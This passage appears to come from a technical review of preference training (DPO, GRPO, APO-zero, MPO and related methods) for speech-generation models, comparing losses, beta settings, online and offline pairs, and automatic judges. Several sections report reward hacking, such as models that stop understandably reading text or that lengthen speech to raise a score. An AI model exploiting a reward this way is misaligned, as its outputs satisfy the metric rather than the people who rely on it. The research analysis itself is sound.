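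Re-encoding improved the recordings' other scores, raising speaker similarity from 0.672 to 0.721 and predicted MOS from 4.07 to 4.35. CosyVoice's design probably explains the improvement. According to Du and colleagues, its tokeniser is the front part of a speech recogniser with a quantiser inserted, and the tokens mainly carry the information needed to identify words. A separate decoder adds the timbre and acoustic surroundings, using a speaker embedding and the voice prompt. Decoding would then replace the original room and microphone with a cleaner rendering in the prompt's voice. Re-encoding also loses some of the wording. When Du and colleagues inserted the quantiser into a smaller recogniser, its word error rate rose from 2.89% to 3.18% on clean speech and from 6.57% to 7.56% on harder recordings.

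This may explain why the two sources had such different effects. After encoding, a pair with a Qwen3-TTS utterance still tends to contain one reading that is more accurate than the other, whereas a pair with a recording often contains two readings of similar accuracy whose main consistent difference is their source. Vu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, recordings should help more when the developer keeps only those that a recogniser still transcribes correctly after re-encoding.

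### Starting with the expert and ending with the student

Vu and colleagues also tried to make the chosen utterance more like the student's own output. In their Bridge training, the student receives the opening of a recording or a Qwen3-TTS utterance and generates the rest of the sentence. The copied opening and the student's continuation form the chosen utterance, and the rejected one is a complete sample from the student. The same model therefore generates the second part of both utterances, so only the first part differs in origin. The copied opening made up 60% of the tokens for CosyVoice with recordings, 40% for GPT-SoVITS with recordings, and 80% for both students with Qwen3-TTS.

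The first phase was one pass over these pairs. In the second, the partly trained student generated new rejected samples, and the chosen samples became the complete recordings or Qwen3-TTS utterances. The reference model was the original student in both phases. Direct training, which produced all the results above, used complete chosen utterances and the original rejected samples for both passes.

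With recordings, Bridge training undid part of the damage to CosyVoice. It lowered the LibriTTS WER from 4.59% to 4.26% after DPO and from 4.81% to 4.18% after WPO, but both remained above the model's initial 3.87%. It brought no improvement after APO-zero or NCA, which had done no damage.

There is reason to doubt the GPT-SoVITS results, although they look more impressive. Bridge training lowered DPO's LibriTTS WER from 18.12% under direct training to 9.50%, exactly the value before any training. With all four losses, WER ended within 0.01 points of that value, and speaker similarity and predicted MOS matched the untrained model's to the third decimal. Such close agreement is unlikely for four separately trained models whose token probabilities and SEED scores differ, so an error in the evaluation seems possible. On SEED, Bridge training gave a lower WER than direct training only for DPO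 (4.87% against 5.25%). It gave a higher WER for the other three losses, and all four ended above the starting WER of 4.27%.

With Qwen3-TTS as the chosen source, CosyVoice had no damage to repair, and under DPO and WPO the Bridge route was worse than direct training. Vu and colleagues scored the intermediate models to find where this happened. The figures are WER on 1,000 test sentences, where the untrained student scored 3.91% and Qwen3-TTS 3.08%:

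| Loss | After phase 1 (%) | After phase 2 (%) | Direct training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.19 | 4.23 | 3.30 |
| WPO | 3.31 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| APO-zero | 3.39 | 3.38 | 3.31 |
| NCA | 3.48 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

The first phase helped under every loss, but the second cancelled the gain for DPO and WPO. The second phase added 1.04 points under DPO (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50) and 1.01 under WPO (0.68 to 1.39). These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of test speakers but not for variation between repeated training runs.

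By the end of the first phase, the DPO student misread words about as rarely as Qwen3-TTS. The second phase then used that student's new samples as the rejected ones. Training made these samples less likely, raising the negative log-likelihood of a rejected token from 2.76 to 3.30 nats, but that of a chosen token stayed at about 2.42. Vu and colleagues suggest that this discouraged useful behaviour from the first phase. The result resembles the failed second round in Tian and colleagues' experiments, where the rejected samples also came from an already improved model. The cause is still uncertain, because the second phase changed the chosen utterances, the rejected samples and the state of the optimiser together.

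Distance from the original model does not explain the harm either. Vu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained student's next-token distributions on the student's own earlier samples. It averaged 0.64 nats per token after direct DPO training and 0.45 after both Bridge phases, although the directly trained student was the better reader.

### Two opposite findings on β

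Tian and colleagues reported in 2024 that β = 0.01 worked best of the three values they tried, and Vu and colleagues found it disastrous. Both used plain summed log-probabilities, but they differed in almost everything else:

| | β = 0.01 worked best | β = 0.01 caused collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.15 billion parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Chosen side | The model's best samples | Recordings |
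| Rejected side | The model's worst samples | Unranked samples |
| Codes per frame | 8 | 1 |
| Speech per update | About 2.7 hours | 2 pairs |
| Number of updates | About 350 | About 36,000 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The number of codes accounts for some of the gap, because the same β restrains a model more when there are more codes to sum, but the amount of training may matter even more. Adam-type optimisers, which Vu and colleagues used, move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives an upper bound of about 0.036 on how far a weight could move in their runs. For Tian and colleagues, the same product is about 0.0001, some 340 times less. Real steps partly cancel, so the true ratio is surely smaller. But β restrains training only once the margin is large, and a run of 350 small steps may end before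 a small β makes any difference.

The source of the chosen examples probably does not explain the collapse on its own. Tian and colleagues also trained on recordings, at β = 0.01, and report worse results than with samples but no collapse. None of these explanations has been tested. Repeating the CosyVoice run with 350 large updates would take little compute and would separate the effect of training length from the other explanations.

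Evidence from text models points in the same general direction. *Antislop* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases, with β set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. At 1.0, DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1% but suppressed only 74.7% of the list. Quality was markedly lower at the smaller values. Lowering β increased both learning and damage, so the best value depends on how much change the developer needs.

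Settings vary widely across speech models. *LatinX* trained for 4,000 steps at β = 0.3. *GEPARD* (2026), a system for real-time dialogue, used β = 2.0 with a loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the utterance. For a 200-token utterance, this is equivalent to β = 0.01 under plain DPO.

### Keeping the ordinary loss in training

Changing the loss to APO-zero or NCA is one way to stop DPO from destroying a model. Another is to keep part of the pretraining loss. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, trained on

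$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the ordinary next-token loss. Their model generates a single stream of tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. It had learned from 160,000 hours of speech and then from a further 2,000 hours with more accurate transcripts. For preference training they took the texts of a 100-hour Mandarin corpus and generated ten samples for each.

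In the ablation, they selected pairs by CER alone and trained with and without the extra term:

| Training | CER (%) |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.72 |
| DPO alone, 5,000 steps | 4.57 |
| DPO alone, 10,000 steps | 6.41 |
| DPO alone, 15,000 steps | 14.52 |
| DPO with cross-entropy, nearly 20,000 steps | 4.24 |

Without the term, the DPO loss fell almost to zero while the cross-entropy climbed to about 10, roughly its value at the start of pretraining. A uniform guess over 8,192 entries has a cross-entropy of 9.0 nats, so the model could no longer predict which tokens follow which. The DPO loss curve showed no sign of this failure. Both the preferred and rejected responses were samples from the model, as in Li and colleagues' second epoch. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, the same as in the CosyVoice runs, and the damage appeared only after thousands of updates, which fits the idea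 that the amount of training matters.

The weights in the formula may explain why the cross-entropy term works. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so reducing it to zero lowers the total loss by at most 6.9. Any solution that raises the cross-entropy by more than that increases the total loss, however well it ranks the pairs. The cross-entropy term also continues to supply a gradient after the DPO gradient has faded.

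The model with the term also beat the best checkpoint without it, 4.24% to 4.57%. Li and colleagues found the opposite for non-verbal sounds, where plain DPO stopped after one epoch did better than DPO with an SFT term. Xia and colleagues evaluated only every 5,000 steps, so they may have missed a better early checkpoint of plain DPO. Their ablation tests only one weight for the term and does not compare the term with a larger β or a lower learning rate. *EmpDPO* also reports that DPO improved control of emphasis, provided that a replay term kept the model close to real speech.

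The second part of MPO concerns how to combine several scores. For each text, Xia and colleagues collect the best sample on each score into a set of preferred utterances and the worst on each into a set of dispreferred ones. Training draws one at random from each set. A preferred sample must have no character errors, and the two sides must differ by at least 0.1 in speaker similarity and in prosody. They measure prosody as the error in the logarithm of pitch compared with a recording of the same sentence, so lower is better:

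| Pairs selected by | CER (%) | Speaker similarity | Pitch error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before preference training) | 4.72 | 0.548 | 0.337 |
| CER | 4.24 | 0.549 | 0.322 |
| Speaker similarity | 5.50 | 0.576 | 0.283 |
| Prosody | 4.86 | 0.537 | 0.237 |
| Sum of the three rankings | 4.30 | 0.564 | 0.218 |
| MPO's sets | 3.90 | 0.577 | 0.279 |

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, selecting by any one score improved all the others. Here, selecting by speaker similarity made the model misread more characters, and selecting by prosody slightly weakened the voice match. A developer can't count on selecting by one score to improve the others, even with the cross-entropy term.

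Listeners preferred MPO to the starting model in 52.3% of comparisons and called 22.4% ties. They also preferred it to the model trained on summed rankings by a smaller margin, 40.2% to 30.7%, even though that model had the lower pitch error. The CER figures need some caution because the real recordings scored 7.2% on the same test, worse than every model in the table. Either the speakers departed from the script or the recogniser transcribed synthetic speech more accurately, and in both cases listeners may not hear a half-point improvement in CER.

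## Comparisons of fixed pairs with refreshed pairs and online training

In offline training, the preference pairs usually come from the starting model, so they include its mistakes but not those that appear later.

### Why fixed pairs go stale

Suppose a model repeats a phrase in 6% of its samples and drops the last word in 2%, and its rejected utterances contain three repetitions for every dropped ending. After some training, repetitions have fallen to 0.5% but dropped endings have risen to 3%, perhaps because the model also learned from the pairs to stop early. Dropped endings are now six times as common as repetitions, but three-quarters of the fixed pairs still penalise repetitions.

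Old pairs also give a weaker training signal, because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the margin grows. The remaining gradient acts on sequences that have become much less likely, as Vu and colleagues showed for CosyVoice with their probes.

Old pairs can still be useful. The INTP pairs improved CosyVoice 2, although it generated none of them. But a fixed dataset cannot contain examples of an error that first appears during training.

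### New pairs in rounds, or new samples at every step

One remedy is to repeat DPO with new data. The current model generates samples, people or automatic scores rank them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The tuned model then generates the samples for the next round.

The developer also has to decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest one. Replacing it loosens the tie to the starting model $\pi_0$. If every round used the same reward $r$ and reached the exact optimum, the model after $R$ rounds would be

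$$\pi_R(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Three rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore lead to the same model as one round at β = 0.033.

Online methods generate new samples at every update. Much recent work on speech uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no pairs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, apply it in these steps:

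1. The current model generates a group of eight utterances for one text.
2. A decoder turns the tokens into audio, and a speech recogniser gives each utterance a reward $R_i$.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group to obtain an advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
4. An update makes the tokens of utterances with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A KL penalty limits the distance from the starting model.
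5. The updated model generates the next group.

With four utterances and rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the advantages are 0.73, 0.73, 0.24 and −1.70. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that text. Very small differences are a problem because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. In a group of two, the better utterance gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards are. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) limits this by setting a minimum value for the standard deviation of each score.

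DPO itself can also run online. The software then ranks fresh samples into pairs during training and applies the usual loss.

### Accurate words in a flat voice

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues tried both GRPO and repeated rounds of DPO. They trained Llasa-1B, a speech model with one billion parameters, on 36,000 hours of Korean and then on 18 hours of one woman's side of call-centre conversations.

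Their GRPO reward combined CER with the recogniser's confidence in the intended text, and they trained on 1.6 million text prompts. A second GRPO run added speaker similarity to the reward. For DPO, they started again from the fine-tuned model and trained it for three rounds. In each round, people labelled 200 new pairs, and the previous round's model served as the reference.

The test used 50 utterances from real calls. In blind comparisons, 27 listeners cast 596 votes on which of two clips had more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead normally corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

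| System | CER (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 2.90 | 1,150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1,097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1,190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1,064 |
| Supertone (best-rated commercial system) | 2.98 | 1,047 |

GRPO produced the most accurate speech but received the lowest rating. Its pitch varied less than before, and listeners heard the result as monotone. The fine-tuned model's rating was 396 points higher, which implies that listeners would choose it over the GRPO model about nine times in ten.

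Adding speaker similarity did not restore the prosody. The model often read the text and then failed to stop. Shin and colleagues suspect that the model was partly exploiting the reward. This is plausible because the reward limits the penalty for any one utterance. If one output in ten ran on until its CER reached 400%, the average CER would be about 40%, but only that tenth of the outputs would lose reward.

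The evidence that DPO improved the speech is much weaker. Only the second round scored above the fine-tuned model, by 40 points. That gap could easily be chance, because the 596 votes were spread over nine systems and average about 17 for each possible pairing. All three rounds also had a higher CER than the fine-tuned model. That model already beat the commercial systems before any preference training, so DPO does not explain the lead over them.

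The two methods also used different training signals, human preferences for DPO and a recogniser for GRPO, so the comparison cannot show that GRPO itself flattens speech. Shin and colleagues attribute the flattening to the reward rather than the optimiser. Training GRPO with a reward learned from listeners, or DPO on pairs ranked by CER, would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser.

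### A similar reward with better results

Liu and colleagues used almost the same reward, with the same weights, and found no such loss of naturalness. They trained CosyVoice 2 on 4,000 sentences in four languages. Ten native speakers per language rated 30 samples from each model, and the tuned model scored significantly higher in all four languages. In English, its average rating rose from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5. Chinese CER, measured with a different recogniser from the one that supplied the reward, fell from 1.41% to 1.07%.

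They also trained Llasa-1B, the base model for the Korean system. Its CER in Chinese fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, but its naturalness did not improve significantly. The type of token may explain the difference between the two models. Llasa's acoustic tokens carry pitch directly, while CosyVoice 2 generates semantic tokens and leaves much of the acoustic detail to a separate network that GRPO does not change. A transcription reward would then have less influence over CosyVoice 2's intonation. The amount of training may also explain the difference, since the Korean run used 400 times as many prompts. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

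Adding the recogniser's confidence to the reward also breaks ties. Most of the samples Liu and colleagues examined had no character errors, so CER alone could not rank them. But confidence alone then ranks the error-free samples, and a recogniser may be most confident about careful, even speech. The reward could therefore favour flat delivery, although CosyVoice 2's ratings show that this does not always happen.

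### Offline and online training on the same model

*Align2Speak* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to the same 380-million-parameter English model that the group had earlier tuned with DPO, using the same texts and voice prompts. The group tested the model with and without classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without its input and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

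| Training | Guidance | CER (%) | Speaker similarity | Predicted MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.68 ± 1.13 | 0.637 | 4.35 |
| DPO | No | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 0.667 | 4.40 |
| GRPO | No | 0.56 ± 0.24 | 0.759 | 4.39 |
| None | Yes | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.720 | 4.41 |
| DPO | Yes | 0.55 ± 0.10 | 0.729 | 4.41 |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.53 ± 0.16 | 0.783 | 4.40 |

With guidance, the three models have nearly the same CER. GRPO's clearest gain is in speaker similarity, although the network that measured it is a smaller version of the one that supplied the reward. GRPO also made guidance almost unnecessary for accuracy, which saves a second pass through the model at each generation step.

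Fresher data may not have caused these gains. GRPO maximised a weighted sum of CER and similarity, while the DPO pairs came from a ranking that used CER to break ties. The GRPO recipe also generates half of its training samples with guidance, so the model may have learned to imitate its own guided output.

In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same judge for offline and online DPO of a speech model with half a billion parameters. They trained the judge, a network, to predict which of two clips listeners find more natural. For offline DPO, the judge relabelled the INTP pairs. For online DPO, it ranked new samples that the model generated from the same texts and voices.

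On a five-point comparative scale, listeners rated the offline version 0.21 (± 0.12) points and the online version 0.25 (± 0.09) points more natural than the untuned model. They judged 91% of the offline samples and 90% of the online ones to be read correctly, compared with 84% for the untuned model. The online version may have matched voices slightly better than the offline one. Listeners preferred the online version's voice match in 33.3% of comparisons with the untuned model, and the untuned model's in 25.0%. For the offline version, the figures were 29.0% and 30.4%.

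The offline pairs did almost as well, even though they came from other models and never contained this model's own errors. This suggests that stale pairs do little harm over a single round of training, at least to naturalness and accuracy.

The evidence for online training is stronger for models that generate sounds from text descriptions. In *Resonate* (2026), DPO raised one automatic score for such a model from 0.651 to 0.676, and GRPO, an online method, raised it to 0.737. The model does not generate audio token by token, so the size of the gain may not carry over to speech models.

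### What fresh samples cost

Most of the extra computation goes into generating and scoring audio. For the 380-million-parameter model, DPO needed six samples for each of 58,000 inputs, or 348,000 utterances. The GRPO recipe in *Align2Speak* allows up to 2,000 updates, each with 64 prompts and 12 samples per prompt. That is up to 1.54 million utterances, about 4.4 times as many as for DPO.

GRPO can also work with fewer generated utterances. Liu and colleagues' recipe generates 32,000 utterances in one pass over its 4,000 sentences. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of 1,000 updates on 10,000 examples with eight samples each, or 80,000 utterances if each example was used once. English WER fell from 1.51% to 1.15%, and speaker similarity rose from 0.738 to 0.753.

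Fixed pairs and online training differ in how much computation can be reused, as well as in the number of utterances. With fixed pairs, a developer can score the audio and compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, then reuse them in every experiment. Online training needs the decoder and the scoring networks throughout, and each new experiment has to generate and score new audio. A judge with inconsistent scores adds more computation. *GSRM* (2026) runs its model for scoring speech naturalness several times on every response and averages the results.

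Sampling can take up much of the training time. *GROW* (2026) applies GRPO to a model that generates speech through repeated denoising. Cutting the denoising steps during training from 32 to 10 made training 2.6 times faster without loss of quality, which implies that work tied to those steps had taken about 90% of the training time. With five steps, training was four times faster, but quality fell clearly.

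Human labels are the main expense in the Korean DPO experiment, which needed only 600 pairs. *SpeechJudge* puts the market value of labelling 99,000 pairs at about $70,000, or about 70 cents per pair, so 600 pairs would cost about $420. People can't label samples at every GRPO update, so using their preferences online requires a trained judge model.

Refreshing the pairs in repeated rounds takes more computation than training on fixed pairs but less than online training. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), an improved offline method for text models performed about as well as repeated DPO in roughly half the computing time.

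### Why later rounds help in some studies and harm in others

Studies of repeated rounds in speech disagree about whether they help:

| Study | What decides the label | Chosen side in later rounds | Learning rate | Effect of later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Automatic scores | Tuned model's samples | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Worse than before any DPO |
| *SpeechAlign* | Origin of the speech | Recordings | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Better until the fourth round |
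| Xueyao Zhang and colleagues | WER | Tuned model's samples | – | Better |
| Shin and colleagues | Listeners | Tuned model's samples | – | Rating up, then down |
| Vu and colleagues, DPO | Origin of the speech | Qwen3-TTS speech | 10⁻⁶ | Worse |

A high learning rate cannot explain all the failures, since Tian and colleagues used the lowest rate in the table. Sampling from the tuned model does not explain them either, because Xueyao Zhang and colleagues also built pairs from their tuned model's output and saw a gain. The two studies differ in how they ranked samples and in how hard their second-round texts were.

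Experiments with text models support the idea that the labels must be informative. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reversed some of the labels and ran three rounds of DPO. With 30% reversed, the average score on two measures rose from 40.9 after the first round to 54.4 after the third. With 45% reversed, which made the labels close to random, fresh samples did not help and the score fell from 19.3 to 11.3.

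Preference labels may be unreliable when a speech model reads both samples well. If the latest model becomes the reference, every margin returns to zero, so DPO updates return to their initial strength even when the difference between the two samples is meaningless. GRPO at least makes no reward-based update when all the rewards in a group are exactly equal.

The loss function matters too. Only DPO and WPO deteriorated in Vu and colleagues' second phase, so APO-zero and NCA might make repeated rounds safer. However, no one has tested them over several rounds with ranked samples.

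### A faulty score remains faulty

Online training keeps the samples current, but it still optimises whatever the reward measures. In *GROW*, GRPO improved WER and speaker similarity, which were in the reward, but predicted MOS, which was not part of the reward, fell on average. GROW's own online method improved all three, so the side effects depend on the optimiser as well as the reward.

When training Audio8-TTS, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues first used GRPO to reward low WER and high speaker similarity. The average error rate in nine languages fell from 5.41% to 5.01%, but listeners in blind comparisons rated the new model about the same as the supervised one.

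They then added a critic that compares each sample with a human recording of the same sentence. It was trained on listeners' rankings of several speech systems and on copies with shortened pauses, which it had to score lower. After GRPO with this critic, the error rate fell further, to 4.86%, speaker similarity rose from 0.643 to 0.661, and listeners clearly preferred the result. No DPO run used the same critic, so the gain shows that a better score helps, but not that online training is better than DPO.

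The critic created a new risk of reward hacking. Because it penalised shortened pauses, the model could raise its score by speaking for longer. Cai and colleagues therefore added a penalty for samples more than 35% longer than the recording, and average duration stayed within 6% of its initial value.

The choice of which parts of a model to freeze can matter as much as the reward. In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, the successful GRPO run froze the network that produces acoustic detail. A second run used the same rewards and sampling settings but also trained that network, and it scored worse than the supervised model on all four measures of accuracy and speaker similarity.

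Cai and colleagues point out that preference training can make existing patterns of delivery more or less common but can't teach a pattern that the model never produces. This limits online training, but a fixed dataset can include such patterns if some of its chosen utterances come from another model.

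## Tests of the judges that label the pairs: automatic scores and listeners

DPO on the same set of candidates can improve a model or ruin it, depending on the score used to rank them. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*, using a model that picks out one person's voice from a recording of two people talking at once. An autoregressive network generates semantic tokens for that person's words, and a second network, which DPO left unchanged, turns the tokens into sound.

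### One set of candidates, three rankings

For each recording, the starting model generated 16 candidates. Peng and colleagues ranked them by DNSMOS, by WER, and by similarity to a clean recording of the target speaker. They measured the similarity with embeddings from WavLM, a network pretrained on large amounts of natural speech. Each ranking gave its own set of best-and-worst pairs. They trained on each set at five values of β and saved three checkpoints per run. The results they highlight all come from β = 0.9:

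| Pairs ranked by | WER (%) | DNSMOS | WavLM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 12.9 | 3.121 | 0.961 |
| DNSMOS | 16.1 | 3.257 | 0.953 |
| WER | 13.1 | 3.110 | 0.966 |
| WavLM similarity | 12.3 | 3.122 | 0.965 |

The paper also reports 16.9% for the DNSMOS row. By either figure, the model scored higher while becoming harder to understand. A spectrogram of one output shows weakened low frequencies and gaps where the short bursts of consonants should be. DNSMOS rates how clean a recording sounds and does not check its words, so removing a consonant can count as removing noise.

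With further training at β = 0.9, WER rose to 31.6% while DNSMOS stayed at 3.22, still above its starting value, which is a clear case of reward hacking. At β = 0.3, DNSMOS collapsed as well, and the last checkpoint had a WER of 81.3% and a DNSMOS of 1.42. A developer who monitored only DNSMOS would have caught the collapse at β = 0.3 but missed the rise in WER at β = 0.9.

The evidence for WavLM similarity is weaker than the evidence against DNSMOS. Of the 15 checkpoints trained on WavLM-ranked pairs, only one had a WER clearly below the starting model's 12.9%, and more training made WER worse at every β. With WER-ranked pairs, the last checkpoint was better than the first at every β, and WER was still falling at the three largest values when training ended, so longer training might have reversed the order of the two judges. The learning rate, 10⁻⁵, was also ten times the rate at which Vu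 and colleagues' speech models collapsed.

The WavLM ranking also needs a clean reference recording. Researchers have one in this task because they create the mixtures from clean speech. A text-to-speech developer often has only a voice prompt with different words, and similarity to that prompt is a poor measure of whether the new sentence is correct.

### Requiring several scores to agree

In *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration* (AAAI 2026), Junan Zhang, Xueyao Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the same candidate scored better on all four metrics: NISQA for overall quality, DNSMOS for noise and distortion, speaker similarity, and SpeechBERTScore for whether the content stayed the same. The task was to repair speech damaged by noise, echo, clipping or missing high frequencies.

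Their autoregressive model predicts semantic tokens from the damaged recording, and a second network turns them into sound. They tuned it on 3,354 pairs and compared the filter with rankings by one score at a time:

| Pairs selected by | DNSMOS | NISQA | Content score | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 3.294 | 4.556 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| All four scores | 3.331 | 4.850 | 0.803 | 0.904 |
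| NISQA | 3.300 | 4.810 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| DNSMOS | 3.317 | 4.600 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.285 | 4.577 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| Content score | 3.291 | 4.612 | 0.804 | 0.901 |

The filter gave the best result on every score except the content score, where it was 0.001 behind. Using a single score caused only slight losses on the others, much smaller than those in the extraction study. Tian and colleagues also found that ranking speech samples by any one score improved the others. A single score therefore does not always lead to reward hacking, and the table mostly shows that the filter combines the benefits of all four scores.

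Listeners preferred the tuned autoregressive model in 54.5% of comparisons and the original in 24.2%. These percentages are multiples of 1/33, so the test may have included only 33 judgements per model. In that case, the tuned model won 18 comparisons and lost 8, which is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

The other two models in the study do not generate token by token. One is a masked model, which fills in missing tokens over several passes. Listeners preferred the version tuned on 69,456 pairs by 45.5% to 9.1%. The other is a flow-matching model, and listeners preferred the version tuned on 3,428 pairs by 36.4% to 21.2%. Junan Zhang and colleagues also report a collapse when the chosen side of every pair was a clean recording, but they observed it in the masked model, so it doesn't add to the evidence on autoregressive models.

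The source of the pairs also affected the gain. On a second test set, the autoregressive model's NISQA score rose from 4.54 to 4.87 with pairs from its own samples, to 4.78 with pairs from the flow-matching model, and to 4.60 with pairs from the masked model. The INTP experiments in text-to-speech showed no such advantage for a model's own samples.

Keeping only the pairs on which several weak judges agree can make the labels more accurate. Suppose four scores each pick the better of two clips 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All four are right with probability $0.6^4 = 13.0\%$ and all four are wrong with probability $0.4^4 = 2.6\%$, so about 16% of pairs pass the filter, and 84% of those have the correct label. In practice the mistakes overlap. DNSMOS and NISQA are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and four scores that don't measure intonation can all favour the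 flatter reading.

### Rewarding pitch variation and text likelihood

Some rewards target one property directly. Zhijun Liu, Dongya Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models*, used DPO to make a model vary its pitch more. The model, DiTAR, generates one token after another, but each token is a vector of continuous values produced by repeated denoising. There is no codebook and no list of probabilities to add up. Their method, ARDM-DPO, therefore replaces each log-probability with a denoising error. If $E(y)$ is the average squared error when a model denoises the tokens of utterance $y$, the loss is roughly

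$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[E_\theta(y_w)-E_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]+\beta\big[E_\theta(y_l)-E_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

These errors are on a different scale from log-probabilities, so the useful values of β range from the hundreds into the thousands and cannot be used to choose β for discrete tokens.

DiTAR generated 32 candidates for each text and voice prompt, and those with the most and the least pitch variance formed the pair. After 200 updates at β = 200, average pitch variance had risen from 14.2 to 29.2. WER fell from 5.17% to 3.73%, but speaker similarity also fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.765. Twenty listeners found the tuned model more expressive in 84.7% of comparisons, but preferred the original more often on naturalness (13.5% to 5%, with the rest ties) and slightly more often on voice match (16.9% to 13.6%).

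Livelier speech did not have to reduce similarity. When Zhijun Liu and colleagues picked the most varied of 64 samples from the original model, similarity stayed at 0.770. Variance in that test was 26.6, lower than the variance after DPO. The reward has no upper limit that would have stopped DPO at that level.

Training was also unstable. Similarity kept falling at every β they tried, and they recommend stopping early. The denoising error grew for both the chosen and the rejected utterances. In a model without discrete tokens, this is the counterpart of likelihood displacement.

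A second experiment, on long Chinese sentences with repeated phrases, went better. It rewarded text likelihood, the probability that a phoneme recogniser assigns to the intended text. CER fell from 8.37% to 6.32%, speaker similarity stayed the same, and listeners called 88.7% of the naturalness comparisons ties. The best run used β = 1,600 for 9,000 updates of 1,024 pairs, or about 21 passes through the 430,000-pair dataset, whereas Li and colleagues' model began to collapse after one pass. At β = 400 or below, however, both error measures had increased within 300 updates.

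Text likelihood and CER are related but not interchangeable. Picking the best of eight samples by likelihood gave a CER of 6.79%, compared with 4.99% when picking by CER itself. Part of the reward can therefore improve without any drop in character errors.

### Ordered lists for emotional intensity

A binary label records which of two utterances is better, but not by how much. This matters when a user asks for a "slightly", "moderately" or "extremely" happy voice. If the request is for "extremely happy", a pair can record that an extremely happy reading fits better than a neutral one, but not that a moderately happy reading lies between them. *Emo-LiPO* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains on ordered lists.

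Each list contains five readings of the same sentence. For "extremely happy", the order is extremely happy, moderately happy, slightly happy, neutral, and then a different emotion such as sad. The loss compares every two items in the list:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j),$$

where $s_i$ is β times the change in item $i$'s log-probability, item $i$ ranks above item $j$, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is larger for items further apart. By their formula, the comparison between the first and last items has about nine times the weight of the one between the first two. The fine distinction between neighbouring intensities thus receives the least emphasis. As printed, the loss also lacks DPO's logistic function, so its gradient would not fade as the margins grow.

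Lin and colleagues compared lists with three kinds of pairs, using the same 300-million-parameter CosyVoice model:

| Preference training | WER (%) | Emotion recognised by a classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.47 | 29.9 |
| DPO, random pairs | 12.78 | 33.5 |
| DPO, pairs with different emotions | 4.78 | 34.9 |
| DPO, pairs with different intensities | 6.79 | 37.2 |
| Lists, equal weights | 4.15 | 37.6 |
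| Lists, distance weights | 4.26 | 39.5 |

Five annotators compared Emo-LiPO with DPO on intensity pairs. Emo-LiPO won 89.3% of the comparisons on speech quality but only 58.3% on control of intensity, so its clearest advantage was in avoiding damage to speech quality. A list of five contains ten pairs, and no DPO run trained on all ten, so the gain may come from the larger and more varied set of comparisons as much as from the ordering.

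Another speech system, gpt-4o-mini-tts, generated the readings from prompts that specified the intensity. Lin and colleagues used these prompts, rather than a judge, to order the readings. When annotators checked the development and test sets, 91.2% of samples had the expected intensity. Lin and colleagues regenerated the samples that failed but left the training set unchanged, so if its quality was similar, about 9% of its samples had the wrong intensity. Ordering by prompt still gave better control of intensity than ordering the same readings by how close their loudness was to the target's, and ordering by average pitch was worse still.

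### How often automatic judges agree with listeners

The largest test of the scores themselves is *SpeechJudge*, whose trained judge supplied labels in the comparison of offline and online DPO. Xueyao Zhang and colleagues collected human judgements on 99,000 pairs of utterances from six speech models. They then tested existing judges on 1,000 pairs where all annotators had agreed which utterance was more natural. Guessing would give 50%:

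| Judge | Agreement with listeners (%) |
|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | 44.5 |
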